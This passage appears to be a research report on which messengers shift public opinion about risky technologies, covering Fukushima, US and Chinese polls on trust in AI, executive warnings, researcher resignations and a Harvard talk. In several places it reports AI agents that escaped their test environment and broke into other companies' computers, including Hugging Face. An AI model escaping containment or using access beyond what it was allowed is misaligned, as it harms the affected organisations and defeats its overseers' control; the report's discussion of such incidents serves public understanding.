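A side that can afford to repeat its message until the end of a campaign therefore has an advantage, even if its speakers are no more credible. This may have helped the better-funded opponents of GM food labels in California.

Even large news events do not reach everyone. A week after Three Mile Island, despite enormous coverage, 21% of people polled in the Rocky Mountain states said they were basically uninformed about the accident. A scientist's speech or an academy's report reaches far fewer people, many of whom already agree with it.

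If one adult in five sees a message that shifts opinion by five points among the people who see it, national opinion moves by one point. Ten days later, 0.4 points are left. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and a good chance of detecting a change of 0.4 points would require two polls of roughly 245,000 people each. So we should expect a flat trend after a famous speech even if it persuaded many of the people who heard it.

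### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Messengers also have to keep the trust they start with. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence was the experiment described earlier, which used statements about the management of a nuclear plant. The only favourable statement with a strong effect was that local citizens and environmentalists would sit on a board with the legal power to close the plant.

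Slovic gave several reasons for this asymmetry. An accident is a definite event that people notice, whereas years of safe operation make no news. People give bad news more weight than good news and tend to find its sources more credible. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust a company avoid dealing with it and interpret whatever it does as negatively as possible.

It can be reasonable for a meltdown to change someone's opinion much more than a year without one. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, and a listener is 80% sure that each will melt down only once in 20,000 years, as the Rasmussen study estimated. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate is instead once in 1,000 years. After a year without a meltdown, he should be about 81% sure of the lower rate, because a quiet year was likely at either rate. After a year with a meltdown, he should be only 17% sure.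 It would then take about 31 years without another meltdown to bring him back to 80%.

A later survey suggests that people's existing views matter as well. In 2004, Poortinga and Pidgeon asked 396 Britons how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of GM food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with clear views gave more weight to news that confirmed those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect. An accident should therefore do the most damage to trust among undecided people, whom advocates of a technology most need to persuade.

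### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The experts responsible for explaining the accident quickly lost credibility. Haruki Madarame, the chairman of the government's Nuclear Safety Commission, told the prime minister there would be no hydrogen explosion, but a reactor building blew up within hours. The plant's owner, TEPCO, took two months to confirm that fuel had melted, and admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". The plant's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

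At the end of April 2011, Toshiso Kosako, a radiation specialist at the University of Tokyo, resigned in tears as a government adviser because he thought the radiation limit for schoolchildren was too high. Giving up the post made his objection more credible, and it also made the advisers who stayed harder to believe. That summer, the public learned that the Kyushu Electric Power Company had asked employees to pose as ordinary citizens and send emails in favour of restarting a reactor. This gave people reason to doubt whether citizens who defended nuclear power were speaking for themselves.

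After the Fukushima accident, surveys of well-educated, well-off Japanese by the public relations firm Edelman found that trust in the energy industry had fallen from 75% to 29% in a year, and the share who found government officials credible had fallen from 63% to 8%. Trust in scientists in general fell less, but people became less willing to defer to them. According to the science ministry's 2012 white paper, the share who thought specialists should decide the direction of research fell from 79% in 2009 to 45% after the accident. Long-standing critics found a large audience. A book against nuclear power by Hiroaki Koide, a nuclear engineer at Kyoto University whom the industry had ignored for decades, became a bestseller.

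Opinion of nuclear power itself changed more slowly at first. In an *Asahi Shimbun* poll a month after the accident, 41% wanted to reduce or abandon nuclear power, compared with 28% in 2007, and 51% wanted to keep it at its current level. By June, 74% favoured phasing it out gradually. The June question was different, so the two results don't measure the size of the change, but the order of events suggests that the officials' conduct may have reduced support beyond the effect of the accident itself.

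For about a decade, more Japanese opposed restarting the country's idle reactors than supported it. Then fuel prices soared, and support in *Asahi*'s polls rose from 38% in February 2022 to 51% a year later, the first majority since the newspaper began asking the question. Prime minister Fumio Kishida began promoting new reactors between those two polls, which may have helped, but Japanese governments had argued for restarts since 2012 without winning over the public. Their argument became more persuasive when households could see the cost of imported gas on their bills.

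## Whom people say they trust about AI

Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power for half a century but only recently began asking whom they trust about AI, and they seldom use the same question. In polls from 2025 and 2026, Americans trust independent scientists more than the companies that build AI, though how little they trust the companies varies widely from poll to poll. As with GM food, these ratings suggest whom people might listen to, but they don't show who would change people's minds.

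Many of these people are already worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released a week earlier, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Speakers who warn about AI will therefore often be addressing people who already agree.

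### Scientists first, executives well behind

In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 American adults online for a Washington forum on AI policy. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. The general public came next at 47%, followed by state governments at 41% and Congress at 36%. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all.

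The 54% figure for scientists includes people who answered "some", but the 13% figure for executives does not, so the gap in trust is smaller than 41 points. Another 53% of respondents trusted executives some or not much, or had no opinion. If their answers split as they did in two other polls that published every answer, 34% to 40% of all respondents trusted executives at least some. That would put executives well behind scientists but about level with Congress.

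Asked whom they would trust more on AI regulation, 34% chose their member of Congress and 26% chose an AI company's chief executive. The other 40% weren't sure, so many people probably have no firm view of either.

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety. International bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also ranked highly, while one in five respondents said they trusted nobody.

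The survey also described possible future AI systems and asked people to rate lists of the systems' benefits and risks. If the questions followed the order of the published results, people had just considered harms as serious as human extinction when they said whom they trusted. That may have made them warier of everyone, including companies.

### How the wording changes the ranking

Two surveys from late 2025 found very different levels of trust in AI companies. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports 2,036 interviews from late August and early September, commissioned by an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over from November and December. The table shows the share of respondents who trusted each group.

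| Group | Fathom: trust "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" | Anthropic: trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 43% |
| AI companies | 50% | 15% |
| State government (Anthropic: state and local) | 44% | 19% |
| Federal government (Fathom: federal agencies) | 42% | 20% |

Companies came out ahead of government in the first survey and behind it in the second, plausibly because the questions differed. Only the companies can build safeguards into their own systems, so someone asked about guardrails may think mainly about who is able to build them. A question about making decisions sounds more like one about handing over control.

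The surveys may also have offered different answer choices. Fathom's 50% combines the 20% who trusted the companies a lot and the 30% who trusted them some, while Anthropic's report does not list the answer choices. A stricter scale would lower all the percentages but would not easily explain the change in ranking. In Fathom's survey, 22% trusted independent experts a lot, compared with 20% for the companies, so counting only strong trust would have left the two almost level.

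Fathom's respondents may have been friendlier to AI as well: 36% were excited about it and 33% were concerned. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that February and March, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade and 17% positively. A pollster could isolate the effect of the wording by asking random halves of the same sample the two different trust questions, but neither survey did this.

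Other polls add to the confusion by asking about different people or different tasks.

| Whom, and to do what | When | Trust a lot | Trust a lot or some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies developing AI, to ensure proper guardrails | Aug–Sept 2025 | 20% | 50% |
| Chief executives of AI companies, to make decisions about AI | May 2026 | 13% | Not published |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 2026 | Not published | 27% |
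| Leaders of AI companies, with no task named | Sept 2026 | 3% | 24% |

The third row comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and covers all businesses that use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot. The last row comes from Quinnipiac, whose poll followed a summer of news about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, so some of the difference between the first and last rows may be a real loss of trust. But falling trust is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because Gallup's figure was only four points lower than in 2025 and Anthropic's 15% dates from well before that summer.

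Wording affects ratings of government too. Fathom found that 42% trusted federal agencies on guardrails but only 35% trusted elected officials in Washington. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Companies fared better than government in the Pew and Fathom surveys but worse in Anthropic's.

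Fathom found that half the public trusts AI companies, while Anthropic found that hardly anyone does, so companies and their critics can each cite a figure that suits them. Anthropic had no obvious reason to publish a result so unflattering to its own industry, which counts in favor of its figure. The lead of independent experts is more reliable than either figure, because they ranked first for trust in all three polls that compared them with companies and government on a single scale.

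### The difference "independent" makes

Pollsters make experts easier to trust by calling them "independent", because respondents then don't have to judge for themselves whether the scientists have something to gain. Many leading AI researchers work for AI companies, used to work for them or own shares in them, so people may trust a real speaker less than they trust the "independent" experts in a poll.

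*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how national samples of American adults rated AI science and scientists on 13 qualities with ratings of climate science and of science in general. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable. The ratings of AI and of science in general come from 1,716 people in February 2025, and the climate ratings from 1,538 people in November 2023.

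| Quality | AI | Science in general | Climate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

People rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, by 0.59 points for trustworthiness but only 0.26 for competence. An AI scientist may therefore gain more credibility by showing that she has no reason to mislead people than by listing her qualifications.

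Walter and colleagues attribute AI's poor overall rating to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, the measure on which AI scored lowest in both 2024 and 2025. But AI trailed science in general by at least as much on trustworthiness, shared values and personal benefit, so fear of unintended consequences can be only part of the explanation. The overall rating did not improve between the two years even though more people were using AI, which makes it less likely that people were simply wary of something new.

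It isn't clear whom respondents pictured when they heard "AI scientist". It may have been a professor, or an engineer at the company behind ChatGPT. If many pictured the engineer, the study measured distrust of the industry as well as of scientists, and its results would not contradict the high ratings for independent scientists and university researchers.

### Trusting someone to decide and believing what they say

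Most of these polls are about who should have power over AI, but a campaign choosing a speaker needs to know whom people would believe. A voter might believe a chief executive's warning about AI because giving it could hurt the executive's company, and still not want that executive to decide what to do about it.

People can trust a group to make decisions about AI without relying on it for accurate information. The general public came second in the Morning Consult poll, with 47% trusting it to make decisions about AI, though few people would ask a random member of the public how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Those respondents were presumably thinking about who has a right to decide. The published results include a question about accurate information, but it concerned AI itself, which 16% trusted a lot.

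People can also accept scientists' knowledge without wanting to be governed by them. For *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists*, Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,066 Americans in September and October 2025. About 69% agreed that science is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge, but only 34% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public.

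Bryson Gillette's survey is unusual in asking both whom people trust to make decisions about AI and whom they trust for safety guidance. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, people favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Regulators are not among the leading sources of safety guidance that the survey names. Technology journalists are, but they did not rank near the top for making decisions.

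The difference is clearest among the 17% of adults who wanted companies to develop human-expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible. They thought technology companies should decide how to develop it, but they trusted university researchers and technology journalists for guidance on safety. People who opposed such AI, or wanted proof of safety first, also trusted university researchers, although they were the most likely to trust nobody. University researchers were therefore the only messengers both groups said they trusted.

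### Differences between audiences

Democrats and Republicans in the U.S. differ much more over whether they trust scientists than over how risky they think AI is. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025 (*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They found that 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. Mackey and colleagues then combined this survey with two others, on gene editing and lab-grown brain tissue, and found that 68% of Democrats agreed that scientists act in the public's best interests, compared with 43% of independents and 35% of Republicans.

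Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the gap between the parties' trust in scientists is much wider than it was before the COVID-19 pandemic, because Republicans lost confidence while Democrats hardly changed. Republicans still trust scientists more than big business. In the Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's spring 2026 survey, *How Americans' Views Have Changed Under Trump*, 39% of Republicans trusted scientists and 12% trusted big corporations, compared with 82% and 7% of Democrats.

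The parties are closer on AI specifically. In Fathom's survey, 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted independent experts to ensure proper guardrails. Walter and colleagues found a similar pattern without using the word "independent". In 2025, liberals rated science in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI science only 0.28 points higher. Scientists may therefore face less distrust from Republicans when talking about AI than when talking about the climate, at least until politicians make AI a party issue.

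Republicans are also more likely to trust companies. In Fathom's survey, 55% of Republicans trusted technology companies, compared with 50% of Democrats and 41% of independents. Almost the same share of Republicans trusted independent experts. Companies' advantage among Republicans may be shrinking, since Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% among Republicans between 2025 and 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

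Politicians' ratings, unlike scientists', depend heavily on party, even where the parties want similar things. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest on any of the eight issues tested. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, and that 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of it.

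Heavy users of AI trust its executives more than other people do. Among the 18% of Morning Consult's respondents who used AI several times a day, 44% would trust an AI company's chief executive more than their member of Congress on regulation, and 34% would trust the member of Congress more. This group included only about 270 people, so the 10-point lead is just within what chance could produce. The poll also doesn't show whether using AI makes people trust executives more or whether people who already trust the industry use its products more.

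People can trust AI companies and still want the government involved in AI. Anthropic found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than the public overall did, but they also trusted every other institution more. Of these daily users, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public overall.

The people who trust nobody are harder to reach. In Bryson Gillette's survey, they made up about 20% of all adults, but 35% of those who had never used AI, 29% of conservatives, and 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. The very concerned people among them already believe AI is risky, but they might still reject an expert's advice on what to do about it.

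Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people trust experts more. Bryson Gillette asked adults 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of the quarter who scored highest, 26% trusted nobody for safety guidance, while the lowest scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. However, some of the correct answers were alarming, such as that AI can already deceive people, so a high score may partly reflect having heard more warnings.

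American ratings of government are a poor guide to other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. It reports that 31% of people in the United States trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the share was 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. An official who explains the risks of AI in Singapore can therefore start with more public trust than any group had in the American polls, including independent scientists.

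## How warnings about AI from executives, scientists and former insiders have fared

In the disputes over GM food and nuclear power, companies reassured the public while their opponents warned of danger. With AI, the heads of several leading companies have said that the technology could wipe out humanity. AI researchers also disagree about the gravest risks, so no national academy could give a verdict as clear as the one on GM crops. Many people who speak about AI want to raise concern rather than calm it, which may be easier because people tend to give bad news about a risk more weight than good news.

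### When the company gives the warning

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

A company's admission that its product is dangerous can be very persuasive, but only if listeners think the admission hurts the company (see the earlier section on industry). An executive might also warn about AI to make his product sound powerful, or because he hopes for rules that only large companies can afford. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI gravely endangers humanity. The table shows how much an executive's warning should change that estimate.

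| What the listener thinks of the executives | Chance they warn if the danger is real | Chance they warn if it is not | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning hurts their business, so they would do it only for a good reason | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| They are sincere, but surrounded by people who overrate the danger | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| The warning is marketing or a bid for favourable rules | 50% | 40% | 24% |

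In the first case, the executives are ten times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it is not. In the last case, they are only 1.25 times as likely. In the middle case, the listener suspects them of knowledge bias, meaning they may believe what they say and still be wrong.

Americans lean towards thinking the executives are sincere. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for *Politico* on 13–15 September, days after Amodei's essay. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% called such warnings marketing. Yet in the Quinnipiac University Poll released two weeks later, only 24% had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people apparently think the executives' warnings are sincere but still distrust them.

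In the same *Politico* poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Landymore concludes that the public largely believes what AI leaders are saying. The poll can't show that the leaders persuaded anyone, because it did not measure people's earlier views. Someone who already feared AI would also have good reason to think the warnings sincere, just as people who dislike GM food tend to distrust whoever approves it.

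Executives could make their warnings more convincing by acting on them even when doing so hurts their own interests. Their record of doing this is mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated AI models that had broken into other organisations' computers. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Warnings seem likely to put off buyers at such a time, which is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, unless investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

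### An executive's forecast and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested the executives' warnings on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The groups were held in two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The script supported AI safety rules and covered familiar problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, before catastrophe.

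The script in the first round cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six proposed policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The executives' warnings were therefore not needed to win that support.

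Between the rounds, more details emerged about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

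Believing that the break-in happened takes less trust than believing a forecast. A conservative who dislikes Altman can't check his prediction about future AI, but she can check whether a second company suffered an attack, which OpenAI had admitted. The advertisement that turned Californians against GM food labels worked similarly, by pointing out exemptions that anyone could find in the proposed law.

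The focus groups provide only weak evidence for this explanation. Engagious gives no group sizes, and focus groups are usually too small to measure a difference in opinion reliably. Engagious also made other changes in the second version of the script, acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which participants liked much better. A fair test would randomly assign people to scripts that differ only in whether they include the executives or the break-in.

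Participants also heard an optimistic script against regulation, and they doubted many of its promises about health, food production and the economy. So AI companies may find it as hard to convince people of their product's benefits as biotechnology companies did.

### Randomised tests

Experiments that randomly vary who speaks about AI are rare. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 Americans read either nothing or a short text about AI and the environment. Some texts said that AI reduces energy use, and others that it uses as much energy as whole countries. The researchers attributed each text either to a scientist or to a news outlet reporting scientists' findings. Participants then rated AI's likely impact on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and those who had read nothing averaged 8.5.

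| Text | Effect when a scientist gives it | Effect when a news outlet gives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the text made a large difference and the messenger almost none. The messenger mattered for only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and they measured so many outcomes that chance could easily produce one such result.

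Messengers may still matter for AI. A scientist and a journalist reporting on scientists both rely on scientific authority, and neither obviously gains if the audience believes them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much less persuasive the text would have been under an AI company's name.

The negative text also lowered participants' expectations of AI's overall effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive text did not significantly raise them. A speaker who warns about electricity may therefore make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole. However, the negative text was about AI in general, while the positive one was mainly about energy-saving technology in buildings.

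A Chinese experiment, described in Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), used a wider range of messengers. Each of 635 adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social media site Weibo that described an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI system. Participants rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

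Zhang has released the raw data, but no analysis appears to have been published. About 106 people saw each source, so a comparison between two sources could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Even a complete analysis would probably miss the smaller differences typical of experiments on messengers.

No published experiment seems to have compared the same warning about catastrophic AI risk from a chief executive, an academic, a former insider and a scientific body. Researchers could do this with a straightforward experiment that randomly assigns people to six groups. Four groups would read the warning, each with a different one of these sources named, a fifth would read it with no source named, and a sixth would read nothing. If the effects were as small as those of consensus messages, each group would need about 1,090 people, or roughly 6,500 in total.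 For now, claims about the best messenger on AI risk rely on trust ratings or on experiments about other subjects.

### Insiders who left or spoke out

Former employees know more about AI companies than most academics do, and they no longer depend on the companies for a salary. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, notes that Hinton has given nearly all his speeches since then the same title, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" Repeating himself may help, because the effect of a single message usually fades within weeks. But he was 75 when he left, so he gave up less of his career than a younger engineer would have.

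In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI without reprisals. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although the company later let him keep them. Few speakers in the older disputes took such a large financial risk, and taking it should have made him more credible to anyone who knew about it.

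Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Many may only have scrolled past, but few scientists or campaigners in the older disputes probably reached so many people so quickly.

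A month later, David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, left and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

A few resignations are weak evidence of danger by themselves, since some employees of any large industry will come to oppose it whether or not it is dangerous. That explanation fits less well with the support Coxon received from people who stayed. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more worried.

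In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The number of signatories makes the concern hard to attribute to a few unusual people. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and signatories could want a way to slow development without expecting disaster.

Colleagues who agree with the warning but stay at the company may also make it less convincing, because a listener could reasonably ask why anyone would keep building something that might kill everyone. Marks answered that companies are under commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will build it first. This explanation is coherent, but someone who wanted to keep his job would also have reason to give it.

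The AI resignations differ from those of the three General Electric engineers in 1976. General Electric said its reactors were safe, so the engineers revealed a disagreement inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive already says AI is dangerous, so Coxon's main news was his view that the company is not acting on what it believes. The experiment with Mark Lynas's speech cannot show how well this kind of message works, because Lynas was reassuring people and his former allies did not agree with him.

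### Statements signed by many people

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories were therefore independent scientists, while others had a stake in the industry.

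That July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites both results. Neither result shows whether the statement persuaded anyone, since there was no earlier poll for comparison and people often agree with serious-sounding statements in polls.

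In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included politicians, religious figures and celebrities as well as leading AI scientists, so the statement is closer to the Nobel laureates' letter on GM crops than to an academy's review. Readers of that letter hardly distinguished the laureates from an expert panel, so the public may not distinguish this statement from an academy's review either.

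The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent to an academy's review. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of about 30 countries. It sets out the evidence and describes where experts disagree, including on how likely people are to lose control of AI. This makes it accurate but leaves campaigners without a simple statement to quote. There seems to be no poll or experiment on how the public responded to either the 2025 statement or the report.

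### Polls before and after the warnings

Repeated poll questions allow a rough check on whether opinion moved. In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Hinton then left Google and the extinction statement appeared. In a second YouGov (2023) poll, of 1,989 adults on 20 November, the figure was 43%.

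These warnings did not visibly raise concern, but April was a poor baseline. Less than two weeks before the first poll, Musk and many researchers had signed a widely reported letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Concern may already have risen by April, and the later warnings may have kept it from falling further.

Opinion has changed more since then, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% of liberals in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Much of the increase may be recent, because in an early 2026 YouGov survey only 46% of Democrats worried that any technology would end the human race, and that figure should have included everyone who worried that AI would.

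The parties also seem to have moved apart on how serious the risks are. In the University of Wisconsin's survey of October 2025, almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a 24-point gap.

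The warnings may have persuaded mainly liberals, as the first round of focus groups would suggest. President Trump could also have cancelled out their effect on conservatives by dismissing the warnings about human extinction, as Anadolu Agency notes he did. A party leader's opinion often sways supporters more than an argument does. Conservatives did not become less worried, so there is no sign that the warnings backfired.

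Answers to other questions have changed little. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same as in March, although the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came in between. People may think of extinction and daily life separately, so a warning about extinction could persuade them without changing this answer. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

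Most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast when executives called for a slowdown in September. YouGov (2026) found that 71% held this view in May, and Ortutay and Sanders reported 64% in October, after all the warnings. Because the two figures come from different pollsters, they don't show a fall, but they give no sign of a rise.

### How far AI researchers agree

A consensus message requires experts to agree, and surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions of whether they do. In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, at 5% or more. In one version of the question, the average answer was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

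Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect catastrophe. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that campaign on extinction risk. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether researchers are worried about extinction, and that at least one survey should cover the question.

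*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Asked to say in their own words what one thing worried them most, the researchers gave 3,718 answers. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were much more common. In the full sample, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey.

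These results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar mixture among 111 AI experts. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

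Field sorts the experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who expect it to become an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning those ideas may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

Most of the researchers contacted for these surveys didn't reply, which is a serious weakness. The response rate was about 14% for AI Impacts, 10% for Field and 8% for O'Donovan and colleagues. AI has also advanced a great deal since AI Impacts and O'Donovan and colleagues collected their responses, so researchers might answer differently now.

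A campaigner can therefore truthfully say that most experts in one small survey want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously, but not that most experts expect a catastrophe. Her opponent can quote the 3%. In the *Politico* poll, 37% of Americans called the risk of AI destroying humanity "significant" or "almost certain". If she tells them that half of AI researchers had put it at 5% or less, she might even reassure some of them.

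### A talk at Harvard

The most detailed record of people changing their minds about AI risk comes from a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

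Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

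| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number of people | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
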